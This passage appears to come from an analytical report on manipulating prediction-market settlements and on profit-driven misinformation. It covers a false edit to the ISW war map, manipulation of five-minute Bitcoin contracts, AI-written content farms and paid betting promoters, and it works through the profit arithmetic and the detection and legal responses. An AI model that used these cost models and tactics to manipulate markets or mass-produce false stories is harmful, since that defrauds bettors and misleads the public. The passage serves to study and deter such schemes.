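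The Institute for the Study of War's *Statement on ISW Mapping Methodology* (2025) confirms that someone made an "unauthorized and unapproved edit" on the night of 15–16 November, Washington time. ISW apologised and said it had removed the edit before normal work began on 16 November. It also started adding a note to the map to show whether the day's changes were still under way or final. The statement does not mention betting. ISW separately told 404 Media that it strongly objected to anyone using its maps to settle bets and had not consented to it.

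404 Media and ISW give different times for the false advance. 404 Media puts it just before 10:48 UTC (5:48 a.m. in Washington) on 15 November, almost a day before the night that ISW gives. The two accounts would agree if the edit appeared at that hour on 16 November.

Nobody has publicly proved who made the edit or whether that person had a bet. Responsible Statecraft's *Think tanker altered Ukraine war map before big Polymarket payout* reports that on 18 November ISW removed a geospatial researcher's name from its maps and website. An unnamed source said ISW had fired a staff member, but ISW did not confirm this. The timing makes betting a likely motive, though it does not rule out a mistake by someone who had not bet.

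Some Polymarket users also suspected interference with an earlier ISW map, which showed Russia holding a railway in Kupiansk on 29 October, just before another bet settled. Two rival maps showed no such advance. This is weak evidence of interference, because the front line was hard to establish and people who lose bets have a motive to allege cheating.

The Myrnohrad edit needed no persuasion, because someone who could edit the map could change the settlement source directly. Fabian's correspondents had to get an independent journalist to publish something false. Quick settlement made the map edit easier, since the false advance had to last only until Polymarket paid out. In the Beit Shemesh dispute, slow settlement gave traders time to question the claims but also gave the bettors more days to pressure Fabian.

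The most profitable bets on Myrnohrad returned up to 33,000%, which implies a price of about 0.3 cents per contract. At that price, 80,000 contracts would cost about $240 and pay $80,000, perhaps enough to compensate an employee for losing a job. The employee would still need to find people willing to sell that many contracts, and the estimate excludes any criminal penalty.

An operator may not need to influence anyone if a bet depends on a sensor. According to unconfirmed figures from April 2026, a bettor turned $119 into $21,398 on the temperature at a Paris airport, amid suspicion that someone had interfered with the thermometer. If the figures are right, his contracts cost an average of 0.56 cents per dollar of payout, and interference with about a one in 180 chance of working would have broken even, before penalties. AI-written text would not help an operator tamper with a thermometer,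 and the operator would have to risk being seen near it.

### When moving the settlement value pays

Interference pays when the expected gain on the bet exceeds the cost of moving the value that settles it. If a bettor holds N contracts that each pay $1, and interference raises their chance of winning by Δ, the condition is

N × Δ > K

where K includes the cost of the interference and any expected penalty. For a threatened reporter or an edited map, nobody can measure K precisely. It is easier to study when a contract settles on a market price, because the bettor can move that price by trading.

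Dai, Jia and Yu (2026), in *Settlement Manipulation in Prediction Markets*, model a manipulator who holds one contract that pays $1 if an asset's price ends above a fixed level, called the strike. Just before the close, she can buy one unit of the asset to push its price up. She does this when

H(A/ε) − H(P/ε) > A − P

P is the asset's expected value before she buys, and A is the price she pays, which also becomes the new market price. The settlement value includes random noise of up to ε in either direction, so moving the price when it is near the strike changes only the chance that the contract pays. H gives that chance based on the price's distance from the strike. The chance is zero if the price is more than ε below the strike, 100% if it is more than ε above, and rises linearly in between. The left side is the increase in the expected value of her bet, and the right side is the amount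 she overpays for the asset.

In one of their examples, the asset is worth either $1 above or $1 below the strike, 30% of ordinary orders come from traders who know which, and ε is 10 cents. An early sale lowers the price to 30 cents below the strike, where the contract would pay nothing. If nobody suspects manipulation, the manipulator's purchase then lifts the price to the strike and gives the contract a 50% chance of paying. On average, she gains 50 cents on the contract and overpays by 30 cents for the asset, for a net gain of 20 cents.

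A manipulator's purchase has less effect if dealers in the asset expect manipulation, because they treat a late purchase as weaker evidence that the asset is worth more. When a manipulator is behind about 4% of bets, pushing the price gains her 37 cents and costs her 27 cents, according to the paper's formulas. At about 8%, both figures are 25 cents, so she earns nothing from the push. She makes the most money overall by taking part in only about 4% of bets.

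Ordinary bettors lose even if they never trade with her. In the same example, they pay 50 cents for a contract that now has only a 47% chance of paying, because dealers who suspect a push let the price recover less after genuine late purchases. The dealer who sells them the contracts gains part of what they lose, without needing to charge a wider spread.

Pushing the price pays only if the price is already close enough to the strike for one order to change the result. The longer a contract runs, the more likely the price is to have moved well away from the strike, so Dai and colleagues predict that the shortest contracts are the most vulnerable.

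### Bitcoin bets that last five minutes

Polymarket's five-minute Bitcoin contract pays $1 if Bitcoin's price at the end of the period is at least as high as at the start. It opened on 12 February 2026 and at first settled on a single reading of a price that the data service Chainlink combined from many exchanges. About 105,000 contracts traded in a typical five-minute period, compared with $3.15 million of Bitcoin on Binance, the largest cryptocurrency exchange. A manipulator only has to move the price slightly in the last few seconds, not outweigh all that trading.

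Dai and colleagues found that after the contract opened, one-sided trading on Binance in the last ten seconds of each period rose by about 50% relative to the rest of the period. The increase was 3.9 times as large when the bet was still close to even. In those periods, about a quarter of the final price move reversed within ten seconds, compared with a tenth in the others. The reversal is evidence of interference, because a price that had moved on real news should have stayed where it was.

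The study classified the tenth of periods with the most unusual late trading, about 1,600, as manipulated. In ordinary periods, a side with a 90–100% chance just before the close lost 1% of the time. When heavy late trading ran against it, it lost 34% of the time. Heavy selling can change a result whatever the seller's motive, so this figure alone does not prove manipulation. Companies that sell contracts might trade Bitcoin to protect themselves against losses, but they would have little to protect when a bet was almost decided and would normally trade gradually instead of all at once in the final seconds.

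The study identifies 821 accounts as likely manipulators because they made money in those periods. Together they gained $8.2 million in about two months, an average of roughly $10,000 each, and broke even the rest of the time. Small traders lost $7.6 million. The gains include only profits on Polymarket, where trades are public, and not what the same people may have lost trading on Binance. Because the study selected accounts by their profits, some may belong to lucky bettors who did not manipulate the Bitcoin price.

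Two comparisons support the explanation. Polymarket's fifteen-minute contract used the same settlement rule, but late trading rose by only about 7% and there was no detectable price reversal. On 7 August 2026, Polymarket began settling its five-minute contract on an average price. From 14 August that average covered the last 60 seconds, so a push in the last ten seconds could move the settlement value only about a sixth as much as before.

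Most of the unusual trading disappeared. A group of 921 accounts, identified by the same method, earned $7.4 million on manipulated periods in the 79 days before the change and only $8,000 in the 79 days after 14 August. Some of that fall was likely anyway, because the study had picked these accounts for their earlier profits. The results of the bets are better evidence, since they do not depend on which accounts the researchers chose. After the change, heavy late trading against the favoured side no longer made it lose more often than in ordinary periods.

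## Advertising income and creator payouts

Someone who lives on advertising needs only an audience, even a sceptical one, whereas the people behind the late Bitcoin trades needed the price to finish on a particular side of a threshold. Each piece of content earns very little, so the cost of making it matters far more than it did to Jakob or the China Liberal insiders.

### From Veles to Facebook bonuses

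Veles, a town in what is now North Macedonia, became the best-known centre of this trade during the 2016 US presidential election. Young people there ran more than 100 websites about American politics, most of them favouring Donald Trump. They shared their articles on Facebook and earned money when readers clicked through to pages carrying Google's advertisements. In 2017 *Wired* profiled a teenager it called Boris, whose two pro-Trump sites earned him nearly $16,000 between August and November 2016. The average wage in Macedonia was $371 a month, so he earned about eleven times the average over those four months.

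Boris copied most of his articles from other websites, which took him a few minutes each. People in this business could therefore produce text quickly years before language models existed, so the fair comparison for AI is often with copying rather than writing.

Since then social networks have begun to pay creators directly, so an operator no longer has to draw readers to a website to earn money. Meta released its Content Monetisation tool in October 2024, according to *Hate for profit* (2025) by the extremism research group ISD. The tool pays for videos, photos and text posts according to engagement as well as views, so Facebook has no single rate per thousand views. YouTube shares advertising income with channel owners, and X has its Original Content Rewards Program. Some TikTok users earned money from racist AI-generated videos, according to The Bureau of Investigative Journalism's *New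 AI video tools are fuelling violent racism on TikTok* (2025). The videos the Bureau found had almost 8.5 million views in total.

Advertisers supply most of this money, often without knowing where it goes. *The Disinformation Economy* (Diaz Ruiz, Ulver and Pamment, 2025) cites a 2023 estimate that fake news websites receive 1.68% of digital advertising budgets, or about $2.4 billion a year in the United States. The estimate predates most AI content farms and excludes payments from social networks.

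### Political pages run from Sri Lanka, Pakistan and Vietnam

In November 2025 ISD described a network of 89 Facebook pages and 39 groups with a combined audience of 1.6 million. Most of them posed as British patriots and posted against migrants and the Labour government. An operator in Sri Lanka ran the network. He or his collaborators had created or renamed most of the pages between April and September 2025, and one page had previously belonged to a Mexican church.

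The operator also ran an "online academy" that taught people to earn money from Facebook. In its videos he used ChatGPT to find trending news and produce posts about it, and told students that political subjects spread fastest. He claimed that AI-generated short videos went viral up to ten times faster than other content. According to Tamil Guardian's *Sri Lankan influencer cashes in on UK anti-migrant disinformation*, he also claimed to have earned $300,000. He may have exaggerated both claims to sell his courses, and the earnings figure does not show how much came from the British pages.

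The network's most successful post drew 8.3 million views with pictures of a real anti-migrant rally in London, posted on the day it took place, and did not depend on AI. The ten most-viewed posts drew 45 million views in total. The most popular AI image, of soldiers on the cliffs at Dover, drew 123,000 likes. Some of the pages occasionally posted in favour of immigration, which fits ISD's conclusion that the operators cared about traffic, not British politics.

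An operator in Pakistan told The Bureau of Investigative Journalism that he earned about $1,500 a month from a single Facebook page, Britain Today, which had 192,000 followers (*The devout Muslim making a living from Islamophobic AI slop*, 2026). One of his AI-generated videos, which showed the prime minister, Keir Starmer, in Islamic dress declaring Britain a Muslim country, drew around 400,000 views on Facebook and Instagram. The operator, a practising Muslim who also runs pages of Quran verses, said he spoke little English and had not understood the posts. The reporters doubted that he could have missed the visual clues, but he could plainly run the page without writing English.

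He used xAI's chatbot Grok and Google's image generator Whisk, and copied protest videos from Twitter and TikTok. He did not say how many views he got each month. One million would imply a rate of $1.50 per thousand views, and three million would imply 50 cents. After the Bureau reported the page and a related Instagram account, Meta deleted both and said they had broken its rules on hate speech, harmful misinformation and inauthentic behaviour.

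The largest output came from a network operating mainly from Vietnam. In *Facebook's News Slop Economy*, Lavigne, Desblancs-Patel and colleagues (2026) counted 340 Facebook pages that had published 355,296 posts since the start of 2025, including 3,919 on 4 May 2026 alone. The pages aimed AI-written stories about politics, celebrities and sport at people in Canada, the United States, Britain and Europe, and sent readers to websites that carried advertising. Researchers checked 5,894 posts on the pages about Canada and found 54% false or unsupported. A typical story attached an invented quotation or statistic to a real subject.

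The same story often appeared on many pages, with one politician's name swapped for another's, sometimes from an opposing party. Google's advertising systems and other automated exchanges placed ads from real Canadian companies and public bodies beside these stories. The network's posts drew more than 95 million reactions, comments and shares, an average of about 267 per post, but Lavigne and colleagues do not estimate what the network earned.

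Results vary widely around that average. *Celebrity slop* (Silverman, 2025) examined another loose group of pages, which appeared to operate mainly from Vietnam, and found that one false claim about the television hosts Stephen Colbert and Rachel Maddow drew over 200,000 interactions for a single page. Operators cannot easily predict which story will draw that much engagement, so they have good reason to publish many.

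### Accounts that X showed to be abroad

In November 2025 X began showing the country or region where each account was based. Many users discovered that accounts they had taken for American were based elsewhere. An account named @American appeared to be in Pakistan, and another, which posted about Trump to more than 50,000 followers, appeared to be in Nigeria (Axios, 2025). A fan account for Trump's son Barron, with more than 580,000 followers, gave its location as "Mar A Lago", but X placed it in Eastern Europe, outside the European Union (Fortune, 2025).

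Foreign accounts are not necessarily deceptive. An Ivanka Trump fan account based in Nigeria, with nearly a million followers, stated that it had no connection with her. X suspended both this account and @American. Michigan Public (2025) notes that location data is easy to manipulate, and some users posted false accusations about where others were based.

Axios suggested X's revenue sharing as one possible motive, but X did not publish what any of these accounts had earned. Indicator, a publication about online deception, named Macedonia, India and Bangladesh among the places where people had long run such accounts. Oman Observer's *Based in US or Nigeria?* reports a count of 31 false claims in 15 months by influential pro-Trump accounts that posed as American, or only about two a month. Accounts can also earn money by flattering or provoking an audience without making anything up.

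### What an item earns and what it costs

An item that earns R dollars per thousand views, and draws V views, makes a profit of

V × R / 1,000 − C − D

where C and D are the content and distribution costs of that item. Suppose again that a website earns $4 per thousand visits and a worker earns $6 an hour, and ignore distribution for now. The table shows how many visits a short article needs to pay for itself, and what it earns if 500 people read it. The number of visits is a guess, since Lavigne and colleagues report reactions on Facebook and not clicks.

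| How the article is made | Content cost | Visits needed to break even | Profit on 500 visits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written by hand in half an hour | $3.00 | 750 | −$1.00 |
| Copied and altered by hand in five minutes | $0.50 | 125 | $1.50 |
| Written by AI, checked and posted in one minute | $0.11 | 28 | $1.89 |
| Written and posted by software | $0.01 | 3 | $1.99 |

AI turns a loss into a profit here if the alternative is having a person write each article. Even when a person checks the text, AI saves $2.89 per article, more than the $2 the article earns. By contrast, Sun Zheyuan's saving on his soda ash articles was about 0.4% of his profit.

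A website owner earning $2 an article needs 5,000 articles to make $10,000, the expected return on the $1 million position in the earlier cost model. Those articles would cost $15,000 to write by hand, or $550 with AI and a person checking. The trader with the position needed 200 posts, which cost $88 to write by hand.

The second row of the table weakens the case for AI, because copying articles and reusing them were already profitable. If each of the Vietnamese network's 355,296 posts had needed its own handwritten article, the network would have lost about $355,000 on these assumptions. If each article had served ten posts, the writing would have cost 30 cents a post and the network would have made about $600,000 without AI. A smaller operation may not need AI either. DFRLab's *Coordinated Bulgarian Facebook network amplifies fabricated for-profit political content* (2026) describes a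 clickbait site that published 1,070 articles in a little over two years and probably generated them automatically. Writing them by hand would have taken about 20 hours a month.

AI makes a clearer difference to video. Suppose the Pakistani operator's $1,500 a month came from 150 items, or $10 each, and that a fake speech by a prime minister would take four hours to stage and edit by hand. At $6 an hour, the video would cost $24 to make and lose $14. With AI, it might take 15 minutes of work and a dollar in fees, for a profit of $7.50. At $1.41 an hour, the lowest wage in Musser's range, the handmade video would cost $5.64 and also make a profit. But 150 of them would take 600 hours a month, more than three people's full-time work, while AI lets one person publish that many in a language he doesn't speak.

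Distribution costs limit these operations. An article that earns $2 cannot fund much advertising, so operators pay for followers who will see many later posts. Full Fact, a British fact-checking organisation, looked at Facebook pages that spread fake stories about UK politicians and found that all of them had paid for advertisements there. The pages ran more than 60 advertisements, which reached an estimated 220,000 accounts, and the ones Full Fact saw did not feature the fake stories directly. In the Sri Lankan network, 56 of the 89 pages advertised. When a platform removes a page, its operators lose the followers they paid for, although new pages replace the removed ones. In February 2026 a page called "AU News Today" began publishing Australian political stories much like those on pages the news agency AFP had already identified, according to The Star's *'Industrial' clickbait disinformation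 targets Australian politics* (2026).

As content becomes cheaper to produce, each item should also earn less, because more people will compete for the same readers' time. Some operators have found steadier income teaching newcomers. The Sri Lankan operator charged for his lessons, and the Pakistani one had paid to learn from other creators. 404 Media describes a Hindi-speaking instructor who taught viewers to earn Facebook's performance bonuses by posting AI images of starving and sick people.

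### Betting companies that pay for posts

Kalshi and Polymarket pay social media personalities to share their odds, offering as much as $500 a post, two former employees told NPR, the US public radio network. A website earning $4 per thousand visits would need 125,000 visits to make that much. The payment is formally a sponsorship fee, since it does not depend on how a bet turns out. But the companies want attention, so creators who attract it can expect more work, and false claims may attract as much attention as true ones.

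The cost of producing text hardly matters in this arrangement, because the creator adds a sentence to a chart the company has already made, and the company pays to reach the creator's followers. For a creator with a large audience, the fee is also better than most bets. In the Los Angeles fake-poll episode, $10,000 placed on Karen Bass at Kalshi would have gained at most $317 in the first 15 minutes, while a $500 fee carries no market risk.

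Polymarket's chief marketing officer, Matthew Modabber, sent at least $350,000 to creators from a personal PayPal account, which sent more than $2.5 million to over 800 people in all. The Block's *Polymarket paid creators to stage fake winning bets on dummy sites*, which summarises findings by *Politico* and *The Wall Street Journal*, also reports that some creators promoted Polymarket's odds without labelling the posts as advertisements. Polymarket trained creators to film themselves winning bets they had never placed, using what an employee called "fake money". US regulators are investigating allegations of deceptive marketing, according to Semafor's *Internal videos show how Polymarket trained creators on fake bets*.

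Accounts that look like news services also promote Polymarket on X. CJR's *Polymarket Affiliates Are Spreading Misinformation on X* (2026) reports that the Tow Center found at least eleven accounts that described themselves with words like "news" or "updates" and had a stated link to Polymarket. Together they drew more than three times as many impressions (showings of a post to a user) as Polymarket's own account. One of them, NewsWire, averaged over 200 million impressions a month.

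NewsWire misleadingly claimed that Trump was considering eliminating NASA, in a post with more than 20 million impressions. Another account claimed that over 70% of licensed estate agents had not sold a home in the past year, but the report it cited gave a figure of 5%, for active agents. The Tow Center did not find that each false claim related to a particular bet, and it could not establish whether Polymarket paid these accounts, shared referral income with them or gave them nothing. Polymarket acknowledged the Tow Center's questions but did not answer them. A Kalshi spokesperson confirmed that the company was seeking similar paid partnerships, but said it had dropped its affiliate badges in February 2026 and wanted to avoid association with anything that might move a market.

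Some of the affiliated accounts had built their audiences before Polymarket became involved. An account that posted news of the war in Ukraine changed owners and became @PolymarketIntel. Buying an established account avoids the need to build an audience, which is the slowest part of distribution.

The clearest harm came after the Los Angeles mayoral primary on 2 June 2026. Later ballots in California tend to favour Democrats, and traders expected this. Pearl (2026) reports in *Kalshi Asks Influencers to Take Down Sponsored Conspiracy Posts* that on 6 June the Republican Spencer Pratt still led Nithya Raman for second place by 28.2% to 24.9% of the votes counted, while Polymarket's traders gave her a 95% chance of advancing. Anyone who confused the odds with the vote share could think the result had been decided in advance.

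Several paid promoters encouraged that suspicion. David Freeman, who had 1.7 million followers, asked whether California was cheating, and hundreds of thousands of people saw another of his posts, "They're stealing it, aren't they?" Matt Van Swol shared Kalshi's odds and questioned how nearly all the late votes could go against Pratt. Benny Johnson and Kangmin Lee posted similar insinuations alongside Polymarket's odds. There is no evidence that either company asked for these claims. Emerson Brooking of the Atlantic Council suggested to NPR that a promoter whose market turns out wrong is better off alleging fraud and keeping the contract than admitting that the odds misled people.

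On 5 June Kalshi told Semafor that it had asked Freeman, Van Swol and others to delete the posts because they broke its marketing policies, and the three posts Semafor checked were gone. Kalshi later confirmed that it bars paid promoters from questioning an election's integrity. Polymarket did not reply to Semafor. On 8 June it told NPR that any post denying an election result would break its existing rules on false information, but it had not asked anyone to delete a post. Michigan Public reports that the "paid partnership" labels disappeared from posts by Johnson and Lee. Removing only the label leaves the claim online and hides from later readers that the author had a commercial reason to post it.

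The posts continued after June. In a letter published in August by Senator Padilla's office (2026), Senators Alex Padilla and Mark Warner told both companies that some of the same people were still posting election misinformation as paid partners. In July, several promoters had shared falling odds for the SAVE Act, a Republican voting bill, with comments that supported the bill or cast doubt on elections. X removed some posts under its ban on paid political content after Senate staff or journalists reported them, but others stayed up.

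The senators also asked whether promoters may bet on the markets they are paid to publicise. A creator allowed to do so could collect the fee and then sell contracts to followers, much as Andrew Left traded on his own tweets. The senators cited no case of this. In late October, with hundreds of millions of dollars bet on the midterm elections, The Straits Times' *Prediction markets open new front for US election misinformation* (2026) reported that experts still feared voters would trust the odds too much and blame fraud when results differed.

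### Content farms and other people's bets

In May 2026, the monitoring company Alethea looked for signs that content farms were already following betting markets. Between November 2025 and April 2026, it counted about 1,600 posts alleging that Tim Cook was stepping down as Apple's chief executive and about 1,500 alleging that the food company Beyond Meat had filed for bankruptcy. Posts about Cook rose sharply in mid-November, when the odds of his leaving peaked. Posts about Beyond Meat rose in late March, along with the odds of its bankruptcy.

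Alethea, which benefits if companies worry about this kind of content, asserts no causal link in either case, and other explanations fit the details it reports. Beyond Meat published its quarterly results in late March, which would have prompted both posts and bets. Press reports about Cook's succession could have done the same in November. Apple announced on 20 April that he would step down, so the people who had bet on his departure won because they were right. And 1,600 posts in six months are not many for a company as famous as Apple, since the Vietnamese network published more than twice that number in one day.

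Another of its examples shows more clearly how a rumour can come to be reported as fact without anyone betting on it. A technology publication predicted that OpenAI would buy Pinterest in 2026. Betting markets opened on the question, social media posts treated the prediction as an actual deal, and a content farm published an article headed "Pinterest acquired by OpenAI". Neither company had commented.

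Content farms may have little reason to bet even when they write about a market. One YouTube video about Cook drew 331,000 views, which would bring in about $1,300 at $4 per thousand. To make as much from contracts that rose from 40 cents to 45, its maker would have to bet about $10,600, and would lose money if the odds fell. Alethea describes the advertising and trading incentives as "parallel, not intersecting". Showing that anyone had combined them would require matching the videos' makers to trading accounts, which the study did not do.

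## Detection, penalties and contract rules

Alethea did not match the people who made the videos about Apple to the people who bet on Tim Cook's departure. A regulator could try, because it can demand records from brokers, exchanges and social networks. The operator decides how much to bet and what to publish, while regulators and exchanges influence the chance of detection, the penalty, and whether there is a contract to bet on.

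### What a position gives away

Investigators can expose a political operation without learning who ordered it, as OpenAI did with the Burke Institute campaign. Someone who trades on a false story leaves more evidence, because he needs an account, has to buy before the story spreads, and has to receive the profit afterwards. Investigators can start with the author and check his trades, as China's regulator did with Sun Zheyuan, or start with the trades, as US prosecutors did when they linked eight of the CTRL accounts through shared internet addresses and computers.

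Well-timed trades around one story prove little, because some traders get lucky. Suppose a market has 500,000 accounts, and 1% of them happen to buy just before a false story and sell just after it. That gives investigators 5,000 suspects. If the operator spreads a second false story, only about 50 accounts will have traded this way both times by chance, and after a third story probably none will. An operator who releases 20 rumours because most fail is therefore much easier to find. Real trading is less random, since some people trade on every piece of news, but a short list is still easier to compare with the people who posted the stories.

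The method fails if the operator can open a new account for each rumour without giving his name, so the choice of market matters.

| | Shares and futures through a regulated broker | Kalshi | Polymarket's overseas exchange |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proof of identity | Required | Required | Not required as of June 2026 |
| Can the public follow one account's trades? | No | No | Yes, but without a name |
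| Who looks for suspicious trades? | Broker, exchange and regulator | Exchange and the CFTC | The company and outside researchers |

Brokers must verify their customers and report suspicious trading. In Britain and the EU, investment firms must also report each share trade to regulators by the end of the next working day, with a code identifying the client. The FCA found Christopher Woolcott's purchases of Touchstone shares through such reports. The Anti-Corruption Data Collective's *Profiting from War*, a joint investigation with the newspaper *Der Standard*, found that Polymarket users apparently have little reason to fear being reported in a similar way. Polymarket says it cooperates with the authorities but gives few details.

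Polymarket's trades are public, so outsiders can do some of the detection. Dai and colleagues picked out 821 likely manipulators of Bitcoin bets from public records, and the analytics firm Bubblemaps linked nine accounts that had made more than $2.4 million, almost all of it on US military operations. Neither could identify the account owners from the trades alone. The Anti-Corruption Data Collective reports a growing number of new accounts that place conspicuous bets. If the owners abandon those accounts afterward, a search for repeated patterns will miss them.

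Reports conflict on whether this anonymity will last. According to the cryptocurrency news site ForkLog, a Polymarket executive said in May 2026 that only testers of a new product would have to prove their identity, and only during the test. An undated PYMNTS article, *Polymarket Debuts New ID Verification Measures for Customers*, describes new identity checks and complaints from users who feared the checks would drive away the exchange's core customers.

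Anonymity also has limits. In April 2026 US prosecutors indicted Gannon Ken Van Dyke, a special-forces soldier, on charges that he used his knowledge of the raid that captured Venezuela's president to win about $410,000 on Polymarket. Goldenberg writes that the platforms cooperated with investigators. Van Dyke has pleaded not guilty.

### Which laws apply to a false claim

In the United States, the SEC's Rule 10b-5 forbids false statements and half-truths made in connection with buying or selling a security. The statement must concern something a reasonable investor would care about, and an honest mistake does not violate the rule. The CFTC's Rule 180.1 uses much the same wording for futures, swaps and commodities. The CFTC treats event contracts on the exchanges it regulates as swaps, so a false claim spread to profit from one should fall under that rule.

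The CFTC's chairman, Michael Selig, took that position on television in June 2026, shortly after Andrew Left's conviction. He said that if somebody drove up a price artificially, "we're gonna consider a manipulation action". Breen reports that the interviewer asked about someone who urges followers on X to back one side of a sports contract and trades the other side. Selig said the CFTC would treat it like an oil contract, but did not say where ordinary promotion ends. A remark in an interview carries less legal weight than a rule or a court decision.

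Attacks on a settlement source fit these rules less well. The messages to Emanuel Fabian pressured a journalist, not a trader, so a prosecutor using market law would have to argue that they were part of a scheme to defraud other bettors. Goldenberg considers such conduct plausibly illegal under several existing laws, but wrote in May 2026 that no case had tested those laws against manipulation away from an exchange. Prosecutors could charge the threats and offers of money without relying on market law.

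The EU's Market Abuse Regulation bans spreading false or misleading signals about a financial instrument, including rumours posted online, if the person knew or should have known they were false. It also covers commentators who take a position, publish an opinion and profit from the effect without properly disclosing the conflict of interest. Left's undisclosed trades would closely fit that description. Britain kept these rules after leaving the EU and has separate criminal offences for misleading statements about investments.

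But the European rules apply to financial instruments, and several European countries treat Polymarket as an unlicensed gambling site. Spreading a false story to win a bet there may fall under ordinary fraud or gambling law instead, and the case may go to an authority with less experience of market manipulation. In Britain, cheating at gambling is itself a crime.

China has the simplest rule. Article 56 of its Securities Law and Article 16 of its Futures and Derivatives Law forbid anyone to invent or spread false or misleading information that disrupts those markets. As 每日经济新闻 points out, offenders need not have made any money. That makes cases easier to prove, but also exposes people who make careless jokes, such as An, to heavy fines.

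### How often the authorities act

The time between a scheme and the first arrest, charge or formal notice varies from days to years.

| Case | Scheme | First formal step | Wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emulex hoax | August 2000 | Arrest, August 2000 | 6 days |
| Bets on the Venezuela raid (alleged insider trading) | January 2026 | Indictment, April 2026 | 3 months |
| False Bitcoin approval | January 2024 | Arrest, October 2024 | 9 months |
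| Sham advisory firms | April 2024 | Charges, November 2025 | 19 months |
| Soda ash articles | November 2023 | Notice of case, January 2026 | 26 months |
| Left's Nvidia tweets | November 2018 | Charges, July 2024 | 68 months |

The Emulex hoax publicly halved the company's share price, whereas Sun's articles probably had no effect. A long delay gives an operator time to repeat the scheme and move the money. These cases are also only the ones that reached formal action. The threats against Fabian, for example, had led to no publicly reported arrest or charge almost nine months later.

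Officials have reported few relevant cases. China's securities regulator handled 701 cases in 2025, of which 19, or just under 3%, concerned market rumours. Selig said in June 2026 that the CFTC had brought "a handful of actions" and was sending subpoenas. The US Justice Department called Van Dyke's indictment the first American criminal case arising from bets on a prediction market.

The detection rate is unknown because nobody knows how many schemes took place. They are hard to count because a failed rumour looks like any other nonsense online and a successful one may pass for news. A rise in cases could mean more manipulation or more investigators. Officials may also know about far more schemes than they charge, since a Pentagon official told CBS that there were "dozens" of cases like Van Dyke's.

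Trading data can give a rough idea of what is missing. The Anti-Corruption Data Collective found that bets of at least $2,500 at odds of 35% or less won 25% of the time in political markets, compared with 14% across Polymarket. If 14% is the normal win rate for political bets too, 11 of every 25 wins are unexplained. Leaked information could explain them, but so could good research or a run of surprising news.

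This test would miss most people who spread false rumours, because they sell before settlement. Dai and colleagues' figure of about 1,600 manipulated Bitcoin periods doesn't show how common manipulation is either, because they chose to label the most unusual tenth of periods as manipulated.

### Rules and bans in December 2026

On 4 December 2026 the CFTC approved a final rule on contracts involving terrorism, assassination, war, gaming or illegal activity. *The CFTC Just Wrote the Prediction-Market Rulebook* (Gayed, 2026) explains that the agency will first ask whether settlement depends on an event in one of those areas, and then whether the contract is against the public interest. A 2024 proposal, which the agency withdrew in February 2026, would have banned all such contracts automatically. The new rule takes effect 60 days after official publication.

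The CFTC's review of a new contract may begin after people have started betting on it. The Congressional Research Service's *CFTC Issues Proposed Rule Regarding Prediction Markets* notes that exchanges can certify that a new contract complies with the law and list it without CFTC review. US law forbids exchanges to list contracts that are "readily susceptible to manipulation", but the exchange is the first to judge whether a contract meets that standard, and it earns fees if the contract goes ahead.

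Another CFTC rule, approved in November, will require exchanges to report event contracts from 29 January 2027 much as they report futures, and to collect data on traders' identities (Tupikova, 2026, *CFTC Finalises Event Contract Data Reporting Rule*). That should make it easier to link accounts on US-registered exchanges. On 3 December the agency also proposed limits on advertising, including undisclosed promotion by influencers, but these are not yet in force.

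The Senate passed the DEATH BETS Act on 19 November, making it the first bill on prediction markets to pass either chamber, according to *Senate passes first-ever prediction market bill* (Grigera Naón, 2026). The bill would ban contracts that expressly refer to terrorism, assassination, war or US military operations, and contracts likely to depend mainly on a person's death. The House has not voted on it, and it will lapse unless it becomes law before the current Congress ends in early January.

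Project Euthyna's *Senate passes DEATH BETS Act* (2026) explains that the ban covers exchanges and clearing houses registered with the CFTC. It would therefore not apply to an overseas exchange that offered a bet like the one on Myrnohrad, which Senator Adam Schiff cited in support of the bill. It also would not cover the bets on Bitcoin and the Paris temperature, or the Netanyahu contracts, since a prime minister can leave office in many ways.

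Other bills would restrict who may bet. *Crow, Levin Unveil Bill Barring Officials From Prediction Markets* (Tupikova, 2026) describes one that would exclude the president, members of Congress and Supreme Court justices. *Battleground House members introduce prediction market ban for politicians, federal candidates* (ABC News, 2026) reports a separate bill to stop federal candidates from betting on campaigns. Both could remove some insiders, but neither would stop an outsider from publishing a fake poll.

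US states are fighting the federal government over whether they can apply their gambling laws to prediction markets. In July a federal court temporarily blocked Minnesota's ban, according to ABC News' *Federal court blocks Minnesota ban on prediction markets for now* (2026). In October Utah charged Kalshi and its two founders with felonies, a day after the CFTC sued to stop the state from enforcing its gambling laws against the company. Three federal appeals courts have split on the question, and Vladeck (2026), in *262. Sports Bets, Swaps, and the Kalshi Mess*, expects that the Supreme Court will have to settle it.

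Several European countries have tried to block Polymarket outright. France ordered internet providers to block the site in July 2026, Denmark added it to a list of blocked gambling sites in August (Dawson (2026), in *Danish gambling regulator adds Polymarket to iGaming blacklist*), and Lithuania blocked it in September (Mamudi (2026), in *Polymarket blocked in Lithuania*). France had already restricted payments in 2024, yet the site received 578,751 visits from French internet addresses in the month before the block, according to InternetUA's *Ще одна країна ЄС заблокувала Polymarket* (2026). Some of those visitors may have read the odds without betting.

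### Proposals and objections

Goldenberg first proposes that the CFTC require exchanges to publish their settlement sources and backup procedures, and to watch for tampering or coordinated false stories connected with large bets. He accepts that exchanges are improving their surveillance of trading, but says they have not done the same for the information that settles their contracts.

The exchanges point to their existing safeguards. Kalshi checks identities, and it examined Rahil Prakash's account after the Median polls. In March 2026 Polymarket and Kalshi published pages about market integrity, and Polymarket banned bets by anyone able to influence the outcome, according to Bloomberg's *Polymarket, Kalshi Take On Insider Trading as Scrutiny Grows* (2026). That ban is hard to enforce without identity checks, because Polymarket can't tell whether an account belongs to someone who edits the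 map that settles a bet.

An exchange that watched for false stories would have to examine many false alarms, because posts and odds also surge when real news breaks, as they did around Apple and Beyond Meat. It would not see a private email to a reporter unless the reporter complained.

Goldenberg also wants federal investigators to have a procedure for harassment and manipulation linked to large bets. Such a procedure would have helped Fabian if it had quickly given the police the traders' names, but an exchange that does not collect names cannot supply them. In the Canadian policy report *How Markets Price Reality*, Goodell Ugalde goes further and calls for protecting the people who produce the facts that settle bets. Goldenberg's third proposal, that Congress should spell out how fraud and manipulation laws apply, could deter some operators, but a broadly written law could also frighten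 honest commentators. Short sellers raised the same objection after Left's conviction.

Using several sources makes an attack harder. In Paris, the airport thermometer rose 6°C in 12 minutes while no other station in the area recorded the change. If the bet had used the middle reading of three stations, changing one would have achieved nothing. Suppose an attacker has a chance p of corrupting each source, independently of the others. His chance of corrupting at least two of three is

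3p² − 2p³

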